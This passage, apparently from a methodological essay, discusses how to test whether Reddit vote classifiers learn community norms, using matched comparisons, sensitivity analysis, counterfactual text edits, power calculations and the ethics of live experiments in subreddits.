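The real equation contains some information about format, because one of its ten sentence-embedding dimensions seems to separate text-only discussion from visual showcases. But the ten dimensions capture only about 56% of the variation in the embeddings, so much of the variation in format could remain unaccounted for. The study also adjusts for topic, but it uses at most 25 topics for 100 subreddits, which are unlikely to separate posts about debt from posts about index funds within r/personalfinance.

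Format could also explain some of the local models' high accuracy. The model for r/pcmasterrace, a forum about gaming computers, reached 0.92, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to strong unwritten language norms. But if members post both photographs of their new computers and requests for technical help, a text model could do well just by telling the two apart.

The study's balance check doesn't address this problem. It uses the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The team dropped any stratum in which the average gap across the background variables exceeded 0.30. This limit is loose, as many researchers use 0.10. A stratum could also pass despite a large gap in one variable. With six background variables, for example, one could differ by 0.90 if the other five differed by 0.18.

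A stricter limit wouldn't be enough, because the check compares highly upvoted posts with comparison posts, while confounding depends on whether posts with many questions differ in background from posts with few. Highly upvoted posts and comparison posts could have the same average author history even if inexperienced authors wrote all the posts with many questions. Researchers should therefore repeat the check for each important attribute, comparing posts with more of it to posts with less.

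### Hold the content fixed

Researchers can look for the same content posted with different wording instead of measuring topic and pictures. For *What's in a name?*, Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013) collected 132,307 Reddit submissions of 16,736 images. Each image appeared about eight times on average, often under different titles and in different communities. They point out that titles like "cute kittens" go with high scores because people like the kittens, and that the word "kittens" isn't effective in general.

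They first predicted each submission's success without its title, using the image's own popularity, the community, the hour, and how recently and successfully the image had appeared before. They then used the title to explain the remaining variation, with separate weights for each community. The titles alone explained about 14% of the variation in success on average. The model without titles explained 56%, and adding the titles raised this to 64%.

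This design suits the question about norms better than a single slope does, because it can show that a title style works for the same image in one community and not in another. For example, pronouns and adverbs in titles were associated with failure much more strongly in r/atheism than elsewhere. But submitters chose their own titles, possibly after seeing which ones had failed. The model also doesn't account for who submitted the image, so a popular user with a distinctive style could create a spurious effect.

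Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested their model by posting 85 images twice, once with a title it rated highly and once with a title it rated poorly. The good titles earned 10,959 points in total and the bad ones 3,438. This gap isn't decisive, because the two versions went to different communities and two of the submissions with good titles reached Reddit's front page. Two such posts can account for much of a total, so the share of images for which the good title scored higher would have been more informative.

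Tan, Lee and Pang (2014) also held the author fixed in *The effect of wording on message propagation*. They found 11,404 pairs of tweets in which the same person linked to the same web page in different words within 12 hours, and checked which tweet got more retweets. They also trained a classifier on unmatched tweets, 10,000 of the most retweeted and 10,000 of the least. It was 98.8% accurate on tweets of that kind, but only about 56% accurate on the matched pairs, where guessing gives about 50%.

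Retraining the classifier without follower counts didn't help. Almost nothing it had learned from the unmatched tweets helped it choose between two ways of saying the same thing. A model trained on matched pairs did better, at 66%, so wording has some effect. VASTU's labels resemble the unmatched tweets, since they contrast top comments with ordinary ones regardless of subject or author. Its accuracy could also fall on matched comments, although it starts much closer to chance.

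Readability helped slightly in the pairs, but the effect wasn't significant after correcting for testing 39 features. "Thanks" and "sorry" were among the words most typical of the less retweeted tweet in a pair. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because personal thanks and apologies aren't meant for a wide audience. Retweeting means passing something on, so retweet counts may understate how much readers appreciate kind words. The study pools all of Twitter, so it too estimates average effects.

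For comments, the closest equivalent is to compare replies to the same parent. Take two replies, *i* and *j*, that arrived within a few minutes of each other. In community *s*, the log-odds that *i* outscores *j* are

*b*ₛ(*S*ᵢ − *S*ⱼ) + γ·(*Z*ᵢ − *Z*ⱼ).

Comparing two replies to the same question cancels out anything they share, such as the subject, the person asking and the popularity of the thread. It doesn't cancel out the quality of the advice, which can differ between the replies. With 1,000 pairs in r/personalfinance in which only one reply is supportive, the share of pairs won by the supportive reply has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 54% would be clearly better than even. Repeating this in r/Games would show whether the effect differs between the two communities.

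### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect must be zero, so if the method finds an effect, something else is causing it. For their negative control, Tan and colleagues used 632,000 pairs of tweets that were identical apart from spacing. Wording couldn't explain any gap in retweets within a pair, but the first tweet still tended to get more. The gap nearly disappeared when the user had more than 5,000 followers and posted the second tweet within 12 hours of the first. The correlation between the two retweet counts was 0.85 for those pairs and 0.31 for the rest, so they restricted the main study to pairs that met both conditions.

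A similar test could use comments from r/personalfinance regulars who paste the same explanation into many threads. If identical comments get very different scores, and the differences correlate with posting time, adjusting for wording and author isn't enough.

Researchers can also change the outcome they measure instead of the text. Suppose supportive replies are HIGH 6 percentage points more often than neutral ones, even after adjustment. Researchers can then make the same comparison for replies by other people that arrived next to them in the same threads. One person's tone is unlikely to raise a stranger's score, so the neighbours of supportive replies should do no better than the neighbours of neutral ones. If they are HIGH 4 points more often, supportive replies probably tend to appear in busier threads, and most of the original 6 points may have nothing to do with tone. A difference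 of zero would suggest that traffic does not explain the 6 points, but it would not show whether the quality of the advice does.

### Sensitivity analysis

When researchers can't measure a confounder, they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result. Suppose that in r/personalfinance, after adjustment for timing and author, supportive replies are HIGH 1.3 times as often as neutral ones. A sceptic says that members are really voting for replies that contain a payment plan. If a plan multiplies the chance of HIGH by *k*, and tone has no effect, then the ratio between supportive and neutral replies will be

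[1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₁] / [1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₀],

where *p*₁ is the share of supportive replies with a plan and *p*₀ is the share of neutral ones. If a plan doubles the chance of HIGH and 70% of supportive replies contain one, the ratio is 1.7 / (1 + *p*₀). This equals 1.3 when *p*₀ is 31%. So the sceptic could be right if plans appear in 70% of supportive replies and 31% of neutral ones. Someone could check that by reading a few hundred comments.

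Goyal and colleagues ran a different kind of sensitivity analysis. They added simulated confounders to their model and recorded how strong each had to be to remove an effect, measured by partial *R*² (the share of the remaining variation that a variable explains). Removing the effect took a partial *R*² of 0.13 for questions, 0.15 for readability and 0.16 for discussion prompts. It took only 0.02 for toxicity, so that effect is fragile. The strongest background variable they had measured, the author's average past score, had a partial *R*² of 0.12, and they consider a stronger confounder implausible.

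That conclusion is too confident for questions, where the margin is 0.01. Two unrelated confounders of 0.08 each would together be strong enough. The comparison also uses only facts about authors, such as posting rate and account age. A post's format, such as whether it is a picture, could easily be more closely related to both questions and votes than the author's past scores are. The team could measure this by adding a variable for format and checking how much the odds ratio of 0.71 changes.

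### Why text is a difficult treatment

Feder and colleagues distinguish between studies in which text is the treatment and studies in which it helps to adjust for confounding, but a Reddit comment usually plays both roles. Its tone is the treatment, while its subject and the quality of its advice are confounders. The same few sentences contain all three, whereas in a medical trial the pill is separate from the patient.

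Adjusting for more of the text therefore has a drawback. A crude topic variable misses the difference between good and bad advice. A very detailed description of the text would capture that difference, but it would also capture the tone, leaving no supportive and neutral comments with the same description to compare. Researchers have to decide which parts of a comment to hold fixed, and they can't determine this from the data.

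The meaning of each slope also depends on which other attributes are in the regression. Adding "You've made a great start, and I'm happy you asked" to a reply makes it longer and adds positive emotion words and the word "you". If the regression holds all of these constant, it estimates the effect of support without most of what makes a comment supportive. Goyal and colleagues include more than 100 attributes in one regression, so they estimate the effects of edits that would be hard to make. To estimate what happens when people write more kindly, a researcher should leave out the attributes that kindness changes and keep those that precede it, such as the subject of the thread.

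Finally, the software's score for an attribute can differ from what members perceive. "Great plan, what could go wrong?" may score high for positive emotion although readers see the sarcasm. A similar problem affects the study's largest effect, an odds ratio of 1.43 for a direction in the embeddings. The team named this direction "discussion prompts rather than narrow help requests" after reading the 30 posts at each end with help from GPT-5. The name must also fit the hundreds of thousands of posts in between for the effect to suggest that members reward invitations to discuss. A blind rating of a few hundred randomly chosen posts would help to check whether it does.

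## Edit the text and test the model and the members

Estimates from existing posts rely on finding comments that differ in tone and little else. Researchers can also create such comments through counterfactual edits, which are rewrites that change one attribute of a text and are meant to leave the rest alone. They can then run the original and the edited version through the classifier to test whether the wording affects its prediction, and show both to members of r/personalfinance to test whether it affects their approval.

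Write *x*₀ for a neutral reply and *x*₁ for the same reply with supportive wording. The two effects are

model effect = *f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₀)

member effect = *A*(*x*₁) − *A*(*x*₀),

where *f* is the predicted chance that a reply is HIGH and *A* is the share of members who would upvote it. Averaged over many replies, they give four possible outcomes.

| Model's score | Members' approval | What it implies |
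|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes in the same direction | The model has picked up something that members reward or penalise |
| Changes | No change | The model relies on a proxy, a confounder or a dataset artefact |
| No change | Changes | Members have a preference that the model missed |
| No change | No change | Tone matters to neither, at least in these replies |

Only the first outcome supports the claim that the model learned a norm. If the score rises while approval falls, the model is worse than no model on this attribute, because a feed built on it would promote replies that members like less. The third outcome could occur if moderators had deleted every unkind reply.

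Even the first outcome doesn't rule out a spurious correlation. In the earlier example, supportive wording was truly worth 5 percentage points, but posting time made it look like 17.5. Adding supportive wording would raise both the model's score and members' approval, although most of the effect the model learned came from posting time. Researchers should therefore edit several attributes and compare the sizes of the effects. If supportive wording changes the model's score the most but members' approval the least, it isn't very reassuring that both change in the same direction.

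### How to edit a reply

Suppose the edit is meant to add warmth to the reply "Start with the card that has the highest rate and pay the minimum on the others." Beginning with "I'm sorry you're dealing with this, and well done for asking" comes closer to changing only the tone than "This is very fixable", which also tells the poster something about their debt. The first opening adds 11 words, so the edit needs a control that adds 11 words without any warmth, such as "This is a reply to your question about the three cards."

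If the model gives the original reply a 40% chance of being HIGH, the control 45% and the supportive version 47%, most of the increase comes from having an extra sentence. Members should also see all three versions, because the control sentence is pointless and they might prefer the supportive version to the control only because it is less annoying.

The whole test could go like this:

1. Draw 200 replies from r/personalfinance threads that the model never saw in training. Add supportive wording to the neutral ones and remove it from the supportive ones.
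2. Write a control version of each reply.
3. Ask two people who don't know the hypothesis to check that the advice, the numbers and the facts are unchanged, and that the supportive and control versions are equally long. Discard the edits that fail.
4. Score every version with the model.
5. Show the versions to members, together with the original question but without votes, usernames or timestamps, and ask which they would upvote.
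6. Repeat the test in a second community where the researchers have predicted no effect, perhaps r/AskHistorians because of its neutral tone.

Testing one phrasing isn't enough, because a language model's output may depend on how an edit expresses an attribute as well as on the attribute itself, as *Compared to What?* (2026) points out. For example, a model might have learned that "well done" goes with high scores and ignore every other kind of encouragement. The paper lists established remedies, including varying the phrasing and checking that the effect is stable. For the 200 replies, that could mean writing five supportive openers and reporting the result for each.

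Editing in both directions matters because adding an attribute and removing it can have different effects. In the earlier example, reassurance raised members' approval by 20 points when the reply contained a plan and lowered it by 20 points when it didn't. If 80% of the supportive replies and 20% of the neutral ones contain a plan, removing reassurance from the supportive replies lowers approval by 12 points on average. But adding it to the neutral replies also lowers approval by 12 points on average, because most of them have no plan. Someone who only removed reassurance would conclude that members want more of it.

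*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied such a two-way test to reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots on the scores. GPT-4o suggested behaviours that might explain why one answer in a pair had scored higher than the other. The team then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should have raised its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should have lowered it. Only 35% to 38% of the explanations passed both tests. Smaller models trained on the results of such tests produced explanations that passed 38% to 48% of the time. Some failures may be due to bad rewrites, but the results suggest that an explanation may be wrong even when it seems obvious from an attribution chart.

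### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose members choose the supportive version over the control 55% of the time. To distinguish this from 50% with a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists), the researchers need

*n* = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / 0.05² ≈ 780

independent judgements. A 60% preference would need only about 190, and a 52% preference about 4,900.

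Judgements by the same person aren't independent, since some people like warmth in every reply. If each member judges *m* pairs and the correlation between two of their judgements is *r*, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 20 pairs each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the study needs about 1,530 judgements from 77 people. It may need more, because judgements of the same pair are also correlated.

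The second community, r/AskHistorians, needs a larger panel. With 780 judgements, a result of 51% has a 95% interval from about 47.5% to 54.5%, which hardly rules out a preference like the one in r/personalfinance. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points requires about 1,070 judgements. Detecting a difference between 55% in one community and 50% in the other requires about 1,560 in each. Without a direct comparison, a significant result in r/personalfinance and a non-significant one in r/AskHistorians would not show that the communities differ.

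Side-by-side pairs that differ in one kind sentence also make the purpose of the study fairly obvious, and people may pick the kind reply to look nice. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefPalette* that preference data in general has a similar problem, because people who report their own preferences tend to choose the more respectable option. To avoid this, each member could see only one version of a reply, mixed in with unedited replies, and decide whether to upvote it. That design is less efficient than showing pairs, since telling an upvote rate of 35% from one of 30% takes about 1,380 judgements per version.

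### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal account of what it means for a model to ignore an attribute. Let *X* be the text, *Z* the attribute and *X*(*z*) the text that would have existed if *Z* had been *z*, with all else fixed. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′,

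except in cases with zero probability. In words, changing the attribute never changes the prediction. Eisenstein's version of the idea, discussed earlier, concerned the label instead. The two versions correspond to the two tests of an edit. If a model has learned a norm of support, neither its predictions nor members' approval are invariant to supportive wording. If it relies on posting time, only its predictions change.

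In an example close to Reddit, Veitch and colleagues consider a model that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, and they want its predictions not to depend on whether the review is positive. But an enthusiastic customer may also write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. *X*(*z*) includes all of those changes, whereas replacing "great" with "bad" makes only one. Likewise, a person in a supportive mood might read a post about credit cards more carefully and work out a better plan. Inserting a sentence therefore tests whether members reward its words, not whether they would like the replies a kinder person would have written.

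Nobody observes both versions of a natural text, but invariance leaves a trace in ordinary data. Suppose the text affects the votes, as it does on Reddit, and a confounder links *Z* to the votes. If nothing about *Z* or the votes affected which examples entered the dataset, an invariant model's predictions must have the same distribution for every value of *Z*:

*f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*.

Veitch and colleagues trained models with a penalty for violating this condition. They set up Amazon clothing reviews so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones were labelled helpful. An ordinary classifier learned this link and did worse than chance on test data that reversed it, where 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones were helpful. The penalised models were more accurate on the reversed data, though somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. The penalty has to fit the causal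 structure of the data. In another dataset, where the label influenced the text, the same penalty made the model more sensitive to the attribute.

Applying this penalty to supportive wording in r/personalfinance would be circular, because it assumes members don't care about that wording. Applying it to posting time makes more sense. Researchers could train a model whose predictions have the same distribution for early and late replies, then repeat the edits. If supportive wording no longer raised the score, the original model had probably been using it as a sign of early posting. Like residualising, the penalty can remove too much, for example if early replies contain better advice. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

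### People as editors

Researchers have also used edits to retrain models. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowdworkers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. They then trained classifiers on the original reviews alone or on a mix of original and rewritten ones. The table gives accuracy for a support vector machine (SVM), which weighs individual words, and for BERT, a neural network and predecessor of ModernBERT.

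| Model and training data | Tested on originals | Tested on rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| SVM, 3,400 mixed | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT, 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT, 3,400 mixed | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Linear models trained on either kind of review alone treated "romantic" as a positive word and "horror" as a negative one. The editors had no reason to change those words, so in the mixed data each word appeared equally often with both labels and no longer helped predict the label. The SVM's accuracy on original reviews fell by only 1.4 points.

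However, the rewriting itself can affect the result. When two people edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter, so each produced a different counterfactual. BERT could also tell original reviews from rewritten ones 77.3% of the time. If the edited replies in the r/personalfinance test have a recognisable style, the classifier may react to that style.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a more basic limit, which is that a model trained on edits may learn to rely only on the attributes that were edited. They trained models on pairs of sentences in which editors had changed the label by inserting words, then tested them on pairs in which the editors had added or removed a negation. Accuracy was 55%, compared with 69% for a model trained on the same number of unedited examples.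 The edits had also strengthened some spurious correlations, including the one between negation words and contradictions. Retraining a Reddit model on replies that differ only in kindness could likewise teach it to ignore the quality of the advice.

Kaushik and colleagues' editors knew what makes a film review positive, so they could supply the new label themselves, but no editor can do this for the community norms of r/personalfinance. An editor told to turn a LOW reply into a HIGH one might add encouragement because that seems like what an advice forum would want, and the dataset would then contain the editor's guess instead of the members' preference. Members therefore have to supply the labels. They could also do some of the editing, with one group changing a reply as little as possible until they would upvote it and another group comparing the versions blind. That might reveal preferences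 that no researcher had thought to list.

### Language models as editors

Language models now write most edits of this kind, because they are cheap and follow instructions fairly well. The prompts usually specify what to preserve. In *VoirDire* (2026), for example, the model must "keep every fact, number, name and claim" and add nothing new when it shortens a Yelp review.

Models don't always comply, and some requests are hard to satisfy. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo changed the politeness of users' prompts under instructions to keep everything else as similar as possible. The paper notes that altering one dimension of a text can alter others, and mentions length in particular. Making a text more supportive would also change its length, since it is hard to encourage somebody without adding words.

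Park and colleagues' VALUESCOPE used generated edits to study community norms. Meta's Llama 3 wrote five versions of up to 50,000 comments per subreddit, for example from "very toxic" to "very supportive". Automatic filters for fluency and preserved content then removed 33% of these versions. Annotators who knew the communities checked 195 pairs of originals and rewrites.

| Share of comments that annotators judged to be | Originals | Rewrites |
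|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat fluent | 94.0% | 95.9% |
| Written by a human | 81.0% | 50.0% |
| Good enough to post in the subreddit | 91.0% | 71.3% |

In 86% of the pairs, the content was at least roughly similar. The other 14% passed the filters despite noticeably different content. Annotators said they could often identify the rewrites by their "politically correct" wording.

The larger gap in VALUESCOPE is that no member voted on any rewrite. A model trained on real scores predicted how the community would react, and the finding that r/askscience strongly prefers supportive comments depends on those predictions. The study therefore answers only the first of the two questions. The model learned from comments that people posted, so its scores for machine-written ones may also be less reliable. The scale runs from toxic to supportive, so a rising curve may partly reflect a dislike of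 insults. Comparing the neutral version with the supportive ones would be a better test of a preference for kindness.

PrefPalette, which shares three authors with VALUESCOPE, uses edits at a different stage. A large Llama model rewrote comments at several levels of 19 attributes, including supportiveness, humour and the value of tradition. Small models learned to recognise each attribute from these rewrites. A preference model then learned from 45 subreddits how much weight to give each attribute when predicting which of two comments scored higher. The edits therefore improve the measurement of supportiveness, but the weights still come from ordinary votes, which have the same confounders as before.

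Supportiveness had its highest weight in r/raisedbynarcissists, a support forum, and its lowest in r/DiWHY, a forum about bad craft projects. The pattern is plausible, but the weights are all positive and sum to 1, so they can't show whether a community likes or dislikes an attribute. As a check, Li and colleagues report that verbosity correlated with preference at 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs. The signs make sense, but a correlation of 0.12 explains only about 1.4% of the variation. Li and colleagues warn that the weights could reflect spurious correlations and that no human annotations directly validate the attributes the model learned.

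Their accuracy figures also say something about timing. All the models below were trained on data from 2022.

| Information available to the model | Average accuracy | Accuracy in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Post and comment | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| Post, comment and posting time | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| The same, plus the 19 attributes | 84.9% | 69.3% |

On the new data, posting time added nearly 12 points, while the attributes added 1.3. Much of what a text-only model had learned no longer held the following month, which would be surprising if it had learned mainly stable norms.

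### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for some of the unwanted changes a language model makes when it rewrites text. GPT-4o tends to fix typos whatever else it is asked to do, so the difference in score between a sloppy original and its rewrite includes the effect of tidying. RATE therefore has the language model rewrite the text twice, first to change the attribute being studied and then to change it back. It compares the scores of the two rewrites, and the effect of tidying cancels out because both are tidy.

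Suppose a reply's score is *g*(*S*, *C*) + *h*(*q*), where *S* is its tone, *C* is the content the rewriter leaves alone and *q* covers everything it changes by accident, such as typos. Let *q*₁ be the accidental features after the first rewrite and *q*₂ those after the second. For a neutral reply, the two comparisons give

one rewrite: *g*(1, *C*) − *g*(0, *C*) + *h*(*q*₁) − *h*(*q*)

two rewrites: *g*(1, *C*) − *g*(0, *C*) + *h*(*q*₁) − *h*(*q*₂).

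If *q*₁ and *q*₂ come from the same distribution, their effects cancel on average, leaving only the effect of tone.

Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. A reward model scored one such review −7.6, its rewrite with a different first letter −5.6, and the rewrite of that rewrite also −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. As the team added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, but the double-rewrite estimate (RATE) stayed close to it.

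The correction also changed conclusions about real reward models. Simple comparisons of responses with and without an attribute greatly overstated the effect of length. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

RATE relies on two assumptions, and both may not hold for supportive wording. The first is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. But a model will usually lengthen a reply when it adds support and shorten it when it removes support. The two rewrites would then differ in length as well as tone, and the difference in length wouldn't cancel. Researchers would still need the control sentence or a strict word limit.

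The second is that accidental changes add to the score without interacting with the attribute. Members may not mind a neutral reply that sounds machine-written but find machine-written sympathy insincere. A double rewrite can't remove that reaction, because both versions sound machine-written. Language models are therefore best suited to testing the classifier on thousands of replies. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60. Human editors are affordable for the 200 replies shown to members. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per rewrite, which would come to $130 for 200.

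### Experiments in live communities

A panel measures what people say they would upvote when asked to read carefully. In a live experiment, researchers randomly decide which version of a reply appears in a real thread and count the votes. The voters include people who would never join a panel, and they skim or ignore replies as they normally do. Random assignment also means that posting time and author can't explain a difference in votes between versions, provided that the assignment changes only the wording.

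The outcome is still a score, so it also reflects herding and visibility. Suppose supportive wording raises the share of readers who upvote a reply from 10% to 11%, and the extra early votes move the reply up the page, where 1,500 people see it instead of 1,000. It gets 165 upvotes instead of 100. The experiment correctly estimates that the wording raised the score by 65%, but the share of readers who upvoted it rose by only a tenth. Moderators can reduce this problem with Reddit's contest mode, which hides scores and shuffles comments. Researchers should also use only one experimental reply per thread, because replies compete for the same readers.

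J. Nathan Matias showed in 2019 that researchers can run such experiments openly with a community's moderators. In r/science, which had about 13 million subscribers, he randomly assigned 2,190 discussions to display an announcement of the community's rules or not. The announcements raised newcomers' compliance by more than 8 percentage points and their participation by about 70%. Stating a norm can therefore change how people behave, but the experiment didn't measure which comments members approve of, since moderators decided what counted as compliance. Announcing "be supportive" in randomly chosen r/personalfinance threads would also be a poor way to measure an existing preference, because the announcement might create that preference.

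A study on r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, was received very differently. In April 2025, the subreddit's moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had spent months posting AI-generated comments there to test how persuasive they were. Members didn't know they were part of an experiment, and the subreddit's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments. Some accounts had posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers argued that the test required unaware participants, but decided not to publish after the moderators protested and Reddit threatened legal action.

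Changing the tone of sound financial advice is much milder than inventing a trauma, but the person who asked about their debts may be in real distress and might reasonably object to learning that the sympathy was assigned at random. Asking every voter for consent is impractical and would alert them to the wording being tested, so a live experiment can't be both fully natural and fully consensual.

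A reasonable compromise is for the moderators to approve the study, announce in advance that some replies will be part of research on writing style, and let posters opt out. Volunteers who already give advice in r/personalfinance would write their own replies and approve both versions before one is picked at random, so nobody would post advice or sympathy they didn't mean. The announcement might make voters more suspicious of warm replies, which would bias the estimate downwards, and the study would include only threads whose posters hadn't opted out. A blind panel should come first because it avoids deceiving anyone in distress and is much easier to repeat. A live experiment should follow only if the panel finds a preference worth confirming.
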